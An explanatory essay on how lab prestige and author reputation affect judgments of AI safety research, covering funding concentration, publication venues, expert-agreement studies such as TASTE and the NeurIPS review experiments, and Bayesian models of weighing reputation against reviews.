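# Separating lab prestige from research quality in judging AI safety work

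## What prestige and quality mean, and how AI safety research reaches its readers

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of making such systems act as people intend. People who fund, read or build on this work often judge it partly by whether it comes from a famous company, a known author or a selective conference. These signs of prestige tend to accompany real quality, so it is hard to tell how much of a paper's reception is due to its content.

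Status bias is a difference in verdicts on identical work caused by the standing of the author or institution. For example, a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind) and an unknown researcher might each post the same alignment paper on how to catch a language model misdescribing its own reasoning, with the same experiments and the same mistakes in the appendix. If readers think better of the lab's copy, the content can't be the reason. The term applies whether or not readers had decent grounds for judging the copies differently.

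*The Joys and Sorrows of the Matthew Effect*, in The MIT Press Reader, retells a story about the physicist Lord Rayleigh, whose name was accidentally left off a manuscript for the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The committee rejected the paper as the work of a crank, then accepted it after learning who had written it.

### Marks of prestige, parts of quality

Prestige is the standing of an author, organisation or venue in readers' eyes, apart from the content of a given piece of work. Readers can grade an organisation's standing quite finely. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a blog post from January 2026, poses its title question because the safety community already has an informal answer, which puts Anthropic first, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines tied behind it, and Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba at the bottom.

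That ranking is about how much each company devotes to making AI go well, not whether a given paper is right, but a reader who accepts it will probably apply it to the papers too. Authors and venues also have prestige of their own, separate from the employer's. A well-known researcher can post an unreviewed note on a personal blog, and a first-year student can get a paper into a selective conference.

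Research quality is how correct, informative and useful a piece of work is, whoever produced it. Work is correct if the experiments ran as described and the conclusions follow. It is informative if a competent reader understands something new after reading it. In this field, it is useful if acting on the result would make harm from AI less likely. A careful replication can be flawless and teach little, while an essay with a flawed argument may still lead other people to the right question. Usefulness is the hardest to check because it depends on how AI develops over years, so it is probably the quality that readers are most likely to infer from a lab's name instead of judging for themselves.

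### How a name and a verdict come to be linked

Talent and resources improve research quality, because able people with plenty of computing power do better work. Quality raises prestige after a delay, because good papers build a reputation. Quality also affects the verdict on a new paper, as it should. But prestige directly affects verdicts, citations and grants too, regardless of the paper's content. Grants then pay for more talent and computing power, so prestige reinforces itself.

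Suppose a reviewer's score is V = aQ + bP + noise, where Q is the paper's quality, P is the prestige of its source, a is the effect of quality on the score, and b is status bias. An analyst who can't observe Q and compares scores across levels of prestige will estimate b + ad, where d is the amount by which quality rises with each step of prestige. If lab papers average 7 out of 10 and outsiders' papers average 5, the two-point gap could be due entirely to quality, entirely to bias, or to any mixture of the two.

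Talent is a confounder here, meaning a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so distorts the link between them. It raises an author's prestige, and it raises the new paper's score by making the paper better. A mediator is a step through which a cause works. A lab's computing power can be either, depending on the question. If the analyst wants to know whether joining a lab improves someone's research, computing power is a mediator, and correcting for it removes part of the effect being measured. But the analyst has to correct for computing power when studying whether the lab's name sways reviewers, because there it is a confounder.

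One way to separate prestige from quality is to use a natural experiment, in which chance or a rule, not a researcher, assigns a treatment to otherwise similar cases. Rayleigh's paper was a tiny example, since an accident removed his name while the manuscript stayed the same. But a single paper proves little, and the committee gave its second verdict after learning that it had snubbed an eminent man.

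Scientists who are already recognised get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. The sociologist Robert Merton named this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. His 1968 paper, *The Matthew Effect in Science*, drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. Merton later conceded that Zuckerman should have been a co-author, and her omission illustrates the effect. The claim is hard to test because, as Merton specified in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), the contributions being compared must be identical in quality, or nearly so. He thought joint papers and independent discoveries of the same thing came close to meeting this condition.

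Merton's best case is a pair of papers by the geneticists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby, who did the work together, published the papers back to back and alternated the order of their names. The paper with Hubby's name first had about 310 citations, and the one with Lewontin's first had about 525. The two men attributed the difference to Lewontin's being better known among population geneticists. They may be right, but Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's applied it to natural populations, so population geneticists might have cited the second paper more whichever name came first. Merton also quotes the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who gave his student S. K. Roy 95 per cent of the credit for some rice experiments but expected others to conclude, because Roy had no doctorate, that "either the research is no good, or I did it".

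These cases come from older sciences with established journals, so they make the causal link plausible in AI safety but don't show how strong it is there.

### Where the work appears

Safety researchers publish on company websites, on the preprint server arXiv, on two linked web forums and at machine learning conferences. Only conference reviewers regularly judge a paper without being told who wrote it, and even they may have learned the names from a preprint.

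Labs put what they publish on their own websites through a kind of review. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a reported article on the field, a former OpenAI employee describes an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and posts. Most comments from outside the research team concerned optics, not rigour. A former OpenAI researcher adds that claims about how good AI will be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. This testimony is anonymous and concerns one company, but if it is accurate, publication by the lab is weak evidence that a paper is correct, and readers see a filtered selection of what the staff found.

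On arXiv, authors can share a paper before any reviewer has accepted it. Others post on LessWrong, a forum of the rationalist community, or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Membership of the Alignment Forum requires "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment for a living is not enough. An introduction for newcomers, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, describes the members as researchers at organisations such as DeepMind and OpenAI, together with their collaborators. One moderator, explaining a batch of approvals, said that people usually get in by writing good comments on LessWrong, attending certain events, or already being known to the moderator for good alignment work. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* is a complaint by someone the moderators refused. Its author had co-written a post summarising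 70 papers on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), but could not answer comments on it after the refusal. Because an author's standing partly decides access to the forum, it is hard to separate the author's standing from the forum's.

Many authors skip peer review because it is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Someone who expects human-level AI within two years may not want to spend that long on formatting and rebuttals. The reviews can also be poor. Overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT often enough that ICML, one of the large conferences, has condemned the practice. But researchers outside academia gave the AI professor David Krueger other reasons, none of them about the quality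 of reviewing. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy.

A reply under *Publish or perish*, a LessWrong post urging safety researchers to write for academics, defends publishing on blogs, arguing that writing a paper takes time that may be better spent elsewhere and that academics do read blog posts. But researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they ignore the mainstream venues. The Alignment Journal is one attempt to give the field its own peer review. People also rely partly on personal acquaintance when judging researchers. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was vetting applicants for his team, told Transformer that a stranger has to be checked and that it is "just so much easier"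 with someone he already knows.

### Who pays

The labs pay their own safety staff. Much of the funding outside the labs comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. For technical safety research alone, its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives figures of $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025.

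*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, gives best guesses for funding in 2025: $400 million from Coefficient Giving, $60 million from Longview Philanthropy and $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away the money of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Coefficient Giving supplied a little over 70 per cent of the total for all the funders listed. Its expected share for 2026 is about 56 per cent, partly because the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, is due to go from giving nothing to giving $250 million. These shares are approximate because some money is counted twice.

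When one funder is this large, other funders have a harder time offsetting its mistaken view of a person or research programme. Few people make the decisions. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved an initial $10 million for the Fields Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute that would draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. A new organisation has no papers of its own, so a funder has to judge it by its people and plan. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, describes most of the capital heading for the field as waiting on a tiny number of advisers.

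The funders also have ties to the labs. Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and a non-voting observer on its board, according to a New York Times report reposted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. More philanthropic money may therefore soon come from people whose own company publishes safety research. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in its article.

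### Whose papers make up the field

How prominent well-known organisations appear in the AI safety literature depends on who chooses the sample. One public tracker of safety papers started with all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, though NeurIPS 2026 is still to come. A language model read each title and abstract and classed 2,328 of the papers (4.2 per cent) as AI safety. A further search of the full texts for a fixed list of safety organisations and funders found a verified link in only about 600.

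The training programme MATS led 48 of the tracked safety papers, more than any other organisation, followed by the Montreal institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Companies rank highest when every affiliation is counted: Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Even 107 is under 5 per cent of the safety papers. Philanthropic funding is much more concentrated, with 120 papers acknowledging Open Philanthropy, 10 the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 the Future of Life Institute. The tracker misses about a tenth of affiliations by its makers' estimate, and it leaves out all work that was never accepted at a conference. This exclusion leaves a serious gap on some topics, such as AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, on which the tracker found just nine papers.

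A group of social science PhD students took the opposite approach and picked 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand, aiming to capture what practitioners regard as the canon. They began with landmark papers, followed leads from X, the forums and Google Scholar, and checked the result against four expert reading lists. They then mapped which of the 1,815 authors and 363 institutions had written papers together. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each had more papers in the set than any other institution, but elite universities scored well above them on eigenvector centrality, which is high for an institution whose partners are themselves well connected. The labs collaborate comparatively little outside their own circle. People who had held several affiliations were under 10 per cent of the authors but over 60 per cent of the top quarter by betweenness, which measures how often someone lies on the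 shortest path between two others.

The universities' lead may be partly an artefact, because fellows on programmes like MATS can list their graduate school as their affiliation. One critic pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, nearly the size of the whole sample. The sample has a more serious limit for studying prestige, because every paper in a canon has already won recognition, so it can't show what happened to equally good work that nobody noticed. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) has a milder form of this problem, since it draws part of its safety corpus from a list of 35 labs and selected individual authors. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which defines the field differently, finds that the biggest producers of safety articles are Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford.

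The labs' insularity fits the pattern in AI research as a whole. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), a study of AI preprints, finds that academics and company researchers write together far less often than random mixing would predict. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers with Big Tech funding also receive more citations.

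AI safety is also divided from AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as discrimination. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines 6,442 papers on either subject from 12 conferences, selected using keywords and then a language model. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one field. Removing the 400 best-connected authors from the network raised the figure to 90.7 per cent, so a fairly small group accounts for much of the collaboration between the fields. Prestige in one field may therefore count for little in the other.

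## How far experts agree about the quality of AI safety research

To separate prestige from quality, it helps to know how well people can judge the quality of research when they can't see who produced it. One way to find out is to measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often two people who independently judge the same items reach the same verdict. In the best test in AI safety so far, experienced researchers agreed barely more often than two coin flips would.

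### Why there is often no outcome to check

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) divides research tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria and answers that experts reliably agree on. Reasonable experts may differ on fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, which have no clear criteria.

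Research on making models more capable is mostly easy to score, because a team can train a model and see whether its test score rises. In alignment, the outcome that matters is whether a deployed system does serious harm that its makers didn't intend, and nobody can safely find out by giving a dangerous system the chance. Researchers therefore study stand-ins, such as honesty tests, weaker models and signals inside the network. If a paper shows that a detector catches a small model lying 95 per cent of the time, two readers may accept the figure and still disagree about whether the detector would work on a far more capable model that doesn't exist yet.

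Scientists in other fields have judged badly too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and then special relativity led them to drop it. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that alignment researchers can't count on being corrected this way, since the correction might come only after someone has deployed a system wrongly believed to be safe. Their claim rests on argument rather than measurement, and it applies less to well-defined questions in safety work, such as whether evaluation code has a bug, which don't depend on anyone's views about future systems.

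### Ten researchers and 135 anonymous proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examines whether AI models can judge safety research proposals. To do that, the researchers first had to find out how well people can judge them. Joren and Benton work at Anthropic, and Baig was in its fellowship programme.

The team started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, had written for Anthropic's fellows. For each proposal, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a question that might have prompted it. The team discarded the poor questions and added some of its own, for a total of 45. The model then drafted 80 new proposals per question, and several rounds of filtering cut these to three per question. The resulting 135 proposals were each about 250 words long and carried no author's name, so the raters could judge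 them only by their content.

The ten raters came from MATS and Constellation, an independent safety research centre, and had six months to four years of experience in the field. For each question, four of them gave each of the three proposals an overall score from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. They had 90 minutes for five questions, or six minutes per proposal. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores individually.

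Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two people in the other pair, who had not discussed those proposals with that researcher. Before discussion, the preferences matched in 53 per cent of 328 comparisons, excluding ties (95 per cent interval roughly 48 to 58 per cent). After discussion, strong-confidence verdicts matched in 68 per cent of 58 comparisons (roughly 56 to 80 per cent). These intervals assume that every comparison is independent, but the real uncertainty is larger because the same people and proposals recur.

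Discussion alone didn't help, as agreement across all confidence levels fell from 53 to 49 per cent. Strong confidence alone helped only a little, with 59 per cent agreement on 70 comparisons before discussion. The 68 per cent figure depends on few people. One researcher, whose agreement with others rose only from 59 to 62 per cent, supplied 30 of the 58 confident comparisons. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the other 28, which six people supplied.

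For the final benchmark, the team kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion, and let no proposal appear more than ten times. This left 92 pairs. The team then compared the chosen verdicts with other researchers' scores. Often no other researcher had rated both proposals in a pair, so the team sampled a score for each proposal from people who had rated it and compared the two. The scores agreed with the verdict on 77 per cent of the 85 pairs that didn't end in a tie, with a rough interval of 69 to 86 per cent. The estimate ranges from 70 to 82 per cent depending on which pairs are removed to meet the ten-appearance limit. Agreement was 83 per cent when another researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs.

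The 77 per cent comes from clear cases, which the team chose using filters it had tested for their effect on agreement, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the general rate at which safety experts agree. When a grantmaker is choosing between two decent applications, expert agreement is probably closer to the 53 per cent.

However, the 53 per cent figure may understate agreement across the field as a whole. The proposals had all passed the same filters, and 72 per cent of the scores were a 2 or a 3, so many pairs may have differed little in quality. Some raters were judging topics outside their speciality. They were also judging proposals, which had no results, code or proofs to check. I would expect more agreement on whether a finished paper is correct, but most of the same questions about whether the work is useful would remain.

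The recorded discussions give some idea of why the raters differed. Baig and colleagues had a language model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 23 per cent, the raters had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21 per cent, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Misreading accounted for 17 per cent, and ignorance of relevant earlier work for 9 per cent. More careful reading could prevent the misreadings, but it wouldn't do much to resolve disagreements about what to expect from future AI systems.

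In a side experiment, researchers compared AI-written proposals with paraphrased versions of human-written ones, and each kind won about half the time. The raters also agreed with each other only about half the time, so the result is mostly noise, as Baig and colleagues acknowledge. It is weak evidence that the staff of well-known organisations have no better ideas than a language model.

The AI models did worse than the people. Of 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, matching the chosen verdict on 60 per cent of the 92 pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, with 41 per cent. Each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so nearly all the models are statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it had more time to reason. The models gave proposals too much credit for answering the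 question shown, although the instructions told them to disregard this. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that each judge picks it with probability p, and that the judges' errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

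A = p² + (1 − p)², which gives p = ½(1 + √(2A − 1)).

Agreement of 53 per cent then implies that p is about 0.62, since both judges would be right 38 per cent of the time and both wrong 14 per cent of the time, for a total of roughly 53. Agreement of 68 per cent implies that p is 0.80. So judges can be a good deal more accurate than their agreement rate suggests. The estimates are loose, though. The rough interval around 53 per cent is compatible with anything from pure guessing to an accuracy of about 0.70.

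The formula also assumes that both judges are equally good, which is doubtful for the 68 per cent figure because only one of the two had to be confident. If the other judge were right 62 per cent of the time, a partner who was always right would agree with that judge only 62 per cent of the time. The higher figure therefore suggests that the pairs on which a judge was strongly confident after discussion were easier, although with 58 comparisons the difference could be chance.

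A more serious problem is that judges may make the same mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives an example with two judges who are wrong 10 and 5 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong together 0.5 per cent of the time, but if their errors overlap as much as possible, this rises to 5 per cent. When there are only two possible answers, that overlap would raise their agreement from 86 to 95 per cent without making either judge more accurate.

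The TASTE raters could easily have shared a bias. They came from two neighbouring organisations and worked from the same instructions, which described a 5 as an idea at the level of a mentor in Anthropic's programme, good enough to appear on the company's alignment blog. The proposals were anonymous, but the scale used a frontier lab's output as the standard of excellence. If that standard is wrong in some respect, raters who apply it faithfully will agree with each other while making the same errors.

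The formula also fails when there is no single right answer. If one researcher prefers a safe, modest project and another prefers a long shot, p has no meaning, and agreement only measures how similar their priorities are. The 21 per cent of disagreements that concern how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty may be of this kind.

Experts seem to agree more on narrower questions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, had experts rate critiques of arguments about AI safety, decision theory, ethics and other subjects where nobody can look up the answer. They scored such things as how central a critique was and how much of it was correct. On a test set of 52 critiques, four to six raters scored independently, then spent seven or eight hours discussing the critiques. Their distance from the final average (where 0 is perfect agreement)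 fell from 0.08–0.13 to 0.06–0.07, and only three large disagreements remained. Raters could agree on the strength of a critique while holding opposite views about its conclusion. But these raters had talked to one another, and they included the dataset's creators, so the result isn't directly comparable with agreement between TASTE's separate pairs.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues asked language-processing researchers to predict which of two ideas had worked better. The test used 45 pairs of ideas on five topics, one of which was alignment. The majority vote of five researchers was right 48.9 per cent of the time. Using the best-performing researcher on each topic, chosen after the fact, raised this to 60 per cent. The sample is small, but the result doesn't support the idea that experts who disagree are right on average.

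### Two committees, the same papers

Larger tests of expert agreement have used finished papers, though from machine learning as a whole rather than AI safety alone. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two committees that worked independently.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports on 166 papers that two NeurIPS committees each reviewed in 2014. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common. They disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers (25.9 per cent), and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

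Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found much the same in 2021, after the conference had grown more than fivefold. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0 per cent, and 50.6 per cent of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. The 95 per cent intervals for the disagreement rates are 19 to 33 per cent in 2014 and 20 to 26 per cent in 2021. The 2021 rate counts 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews as agreements, and without them it is 26.6 per cent.

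Reviewers in 2021 did not see the authors' names, so differing opinions of the authors probably explain little of the disagreement. The organisers asked the senior reviewers about papers on which the committees had split. They called the paper borderline in 48 per cent of their answers, stood by their own committee's decision in 45 per cent, and thought the other committee had been right in 7 per cent. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or close earlier work that the other had missed.

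The 77 per cent agreement at NeurIPS in 2021 is less impressive than the final TASTE figure, which is also 77 per cent. NeurIPS rejects most submissions, so two committees that accepted papers at random, at the usual rate, would still agree on about 65 per cent of them. The last column below shows how far each group got from chance towards perfect agreement.

| Judgments compared | Number | Agreement | Chance | Distance covered |
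|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE, before discussion | 328 comparisons | 53% | 50% | 6% |
| TASTE, strong confidence after discussion | 58 comparisons | 68% | 50% | 36% |
| TASTE, final filtered pairs | 85 pairs | 77% | 50% | 55% |
| NeurIPS 2014 | 166 papers | 74% | 62.5% | 31% |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 882 papers | 77% | 65% | 35% |

Committees reading full papers thus did about as well as single, confident TASTE raters reading short proposals. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that a finished paper and several reviewers don't remove the problem.

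More selective honours were even less reliable. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the shared papers for a talk or a spotlight and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Another committee would rarely have made the same choice, which weakens the case for treating a spotlight as much stronger evidence than ordinary acceptance.

Reviewers were better at spotting weak work. When one committee rejected a paper in 2021, the other accepted it only 14.9 per cent of the time. Cortes and Lawrence also followed the 2014 papers for seven years and found that review scores predicted citations among the rejected papers but not among the 414 accepted ones. Accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which makes any link harder to see, and citations are a poor measure of quality if prestige attracts them. Cortes and Lawrence also warn against treating consistency as the goal.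 Two committees would agree perfectly but choose badly if both selected papers by the length of their reference lists.

No conference appears to have repeated the experiment since. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) identifies the 2014 and 2021 experiments as the only direct measurements and uses public scores to estimate what a rerun at ICLR would have found. Huang estimates disagreement at 20 to 25 per cent for 2017 to 2025, with no robust trend. When tested against the 2021 experiment, the method somewhat overestimated how consistent reviewing was.

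Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, are more pessimistic. In their simulations, new reviewers would again accept 56 per cent of the accepted papers in 2023, but only 47 per cent in the 2027 round, whose reviews came out in November 2026. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Huang uses scores from after discussion and Arbuzov and colleagues use scores from before it. Arbuzov and colleagues' figures for final scores also show no trend up to 2025.

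Discussion makes reviewers of the same paper agree more, but this may not mean they judge it better. At ICLR in 2025, the correlation between two reviewers' scores rose from 0.15 to 0.33 over the review process. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between two separate committees rose only from 0.575 to 0.586. TASTE shows the same pattern, since discussion did not increase agreement between pairs until the team also selected for confidence.

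Neither NeurIPS experiment reports AI safety papers separately. Reviewers probably agree about experimental safety papers roughly as much as they do about other NeurIPS papers. They may well agree less about work that depends on guesses about future systems, but the only direct evidence is from TASTE, which had ten raters.

When judgments are this noisy, reputation can influence them a lot. A reader whose first impression of a proposal is right about 62 per cent of the time has good reason to look for other evidence, including the author's record, and the noisier the impression, the more that record should count. Noise also makes bias hard to detect. When committees that can't see the names disagree on a quarter of papers, an unknown author whose paper is rejected can't tell whether the cause was the name, the content or the choice of reviewers.

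## When an author's reputation is good evidence

A grantmaker with forty proposals and one afternoon can't read them all closely, and the applicants' records are some of the information that is quickest to check. People who have done careful work before will probably do it again, because their skills and habits carry over. A record also helps readers judge what they can't inspect. Nobody writes down every small check behind an experiment, so readers have to trust that it ran as described, and some authors have earned more trust than others. Strevens (2006), in *The Role of the Matthew Effect in Science*, thinks it hardly needs arguing that a discovery by someone with a record of success starts out more credible than one by an unknown.

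If an author's reputation is evidence of quality, readers who ignore it will make worse guesses about the work. But reputation deserves less weight the more a reader learns from the work itself, and a standard statistical formula gives the appropriate weight.

### Weighing a name against a review

Suppose the quality of one group's papers follows a bell curve with mean m and variance v. A review gives a paper's true quality plus random error with variance n. The best estimate of the paper's quality is then

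estimate = w × review + (1 − w) × m, where w = v/(v + n).

The estimate weights the review and the group average in inverse proportion to their variances. A noisier review (larger n) gets less weight (smaller w), so the estimate stays closer to the group average.

Suppose a famous lab's papers average 0.5 and unknown authors' papers average 0, with v = 1 for both. One paper from each gets a review score of 1.

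| Review noise (n) | Weight on review (w) | Famous lab | Unknown author | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 0 (perfect review) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the noisy review, a reader is right to rate the lab's paper 0.375 higher than the other paper, even though both got the same score. Better reviewing reduces this gap to 0.125. Averaging nine independent reviews is one way to get from the second row to the third, because it divides the variance of the noise by nine. Averaging helps much less if the reviewers share the same blind spots.

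If reviewers' errors are independent, w also equals the correlation between two reviews of the same paper. At ICLR 2025 this correlation was 0.15 before discussion, so a single review deserved about 15 per cent of the weight, and the average of four would have deserved about 41 per cent. Safety experts agree little about proposals, so one quick reading of a proposal probably doesn't deserve much more than 15 per cent.

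Judging individual papers by their group's average leads to many errors, even when the average is accurate. With the numbers above, a random paper by an unknown author is better than a random paper from the lab 36 per cent of the time. About 6.7 per cent of the lab's papers have a quality above 2, compared with 2.3 per cent of the unknown authors' papers. So if the unknown authors write more than about three times as many papers as the lab, they write most of the papers with a quality above 2, and a reader who only opens the lab's papers will miss those.

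The example also assumes that v is the same for both groups. Heesen (2017), in *When journal editors play favorites*, models a case where it differs. An editor who knows an author's average only has to guess how far this paper departs from it. An editor who doesn't know the author is also unsure of that average, so v is larger and the review should count for more. If v rises to 3 for the unknown author while n stays at 3, a review score of 1 gives an estimate of 0.5 instead of 0.25. A score of 2 gives the unknown author 1.0 and the lab 0.875. A reader who uses names correctly will therefore sometimes rate the unknown author's paper above a lab paper with the same review score.

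### Counting the name twice

The formula assumes that the review judges the work alone. Suppose instead that the reviewer has already adjusted for the author's reputation and reports 0.625 for the lab and 0.25 for the unknown author. If a funder mistakes these for raw scores and applies the group averages again, with n = 3, the estimates become 0.531 and 0.0625. The gap has grown from 0.375 to about 0.47 although nobody has learned anything new, and the original review now has only a sixteenth of the weight. After a third round the estimates are 0.508 and 0.016, almost exactly the group averages that someone would guess without reading either paper.

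Grantmaking could easily count a lab's reputation twice, even if the adviser and the fund each reason sensibly on their own. For example, an adviser gives an application a higher mark because the applicant worked at a well-known lab, and the fund then uses the same employer to choose between applications with similar marks.

The funder can undo the adjustment if the reviewer explains it. Subtracting 0.375 from the lab's 0.625 and dividing by 0.25 recovers the raw score of 1. Similarly, Heesen argues that an editor who knows the size of a reviewer's bias can remove it completely, but if the editor doesn't know about the bias, a share w of it remains. A hidden bias does more damage when reviews are otherwise accurate, because the editor relies on them more.

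### When a check makes the name irrelevant

The gap in the last row of the table is zero because, once a reader knows the outcome of a good enough check, learning the author's name doesn't change the probability that the result is true. Philosophers call this screening off. A reader who has verified a proof doesn't need to know who wrote it. If an independent team reruns an experiment and gets the same numbers, readers no longer need the first team's reputation for care as evidence that the effect exists.

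Heesen thinks authors' names are useful mainly in the laboratory sciences, where readers depend on the author's testimony. In mathematics and the more abstract parts of the humanities, a careful reader reproduces the argument while reading it, so the author's name should add nothing. This is somewhat idealised, because a referee may only skim a 200-page proof, and the author's record is then still evidence about the steps the referee skipped.

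Readers can rerun an experiment on a model whose weights are public if the authors release their code, but they mostly have to trust a lab's report about a model that only its staff can use. Readers can check the logic of an abstract argument about how future systems might behave without knowing the author, because the full argument is on the page. But its premises may be guesses about what training does to a model, and the author's record of good guesses would be relevant to those.

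A check replaces the author's reputation as evidence only for the result it covers. A successful rerun shows that the code produces the reported figure, but not how many other set-ups the team tried and left out, or whether the finding will hold for a more capable model.

### Accurate averages, mistaken averages and favouritism

So far we have assumed that readers know the group averages. If the lab's papers really average 0.5 but a reader thinks they average 1, the reader will rate the lab's paper at 1.0 instead of 0.625 when n = 3. Better reviewing reduces this error too, from 0.375 at n = 3 to 0.125 at n = 1/3. In general, the error in the estimate is 1 − w times the reader's error about the average.

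Favouritism, by contrast, doesn't shrink when reviewing improves. A reader who likes famous people, or hopes to work for them, may add 0.2 to their scores whatever the review contains. We can therefore test for favouritism by giving reviewers more time and better evidence. If the gap between famous and unknown authors' scores shrinks, some of it came from beliefs about quality. Any gap that remains under near-perfect review is favouritism. The test can't show whether those beliefs were accurate, because that requires knowing how good each group's work is.

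AI safety seems to lack an accurate measure of the average quality of each lab's papers. Readers usually estimate that average from citations, acceptances and colleagues' opinions, all of which the lab's name may already have raised. Using such an estimate to judge a new paper counts the name twice, in a way that is harder to notice. Relying on a lab's average is status bias even when the average is accurate, but only an accurate average improves the reader's estimate of the paper.

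### Editors who favour authors they know

Academics tend to see it as corrupt when editors favour their acquaintances. Heesen shows that an editor could do so while caring only about quality. In his model, the editor knows the average quality of some authors' work, and these authors are no better as a group than those the editor doesn't know. Reviews are unbiased but noisy, and the editor accepts any paper whose estimated quality is above a fixed bar. As long as the journal rejects more than half of the papers from strangers, the editor accepts a larger share of papers from authors they know.

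This happens because the editor adjusts the estimated quality of a stranger's paper towards the average for the whole field, which leaves few strangers' papers with estimates high enough for acceptance. The estimate for an acquaintance's paper moves towards that person's own average, which is already high for the best of them. The same knowledge lowers weak acquaintances' chances, but the journal would have rejected most of their papers anyway. In one of Heesen's settings, the acceptance threshold is two points above the field's average, the variance is 1 within authors and 1 between them, and the review noise is 4. His formulas give acceptance rates of 3.4 per cent for acquaintances and 0.7 per cent for strangers. The acquaintances' accepted papers are also slightly better, with an average quality of 2.4 against 2.3.

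In this setting, only authors whose own average is above 1 (about one in six) benefit from being known, and the rest would do better if they were unknown.

Heesen cites three studies of economics and accounting journals in which papers by authors with links to the editor received more citations than other papers. This fits his account, since editors who lowered their standards for friends should publish worse papers by them. But well-connected authors may attract citations for reasons other than quality. Heesen also acknowledges that the studies don't rule out editors sometimes helping their friends, because they measure only the net effect.

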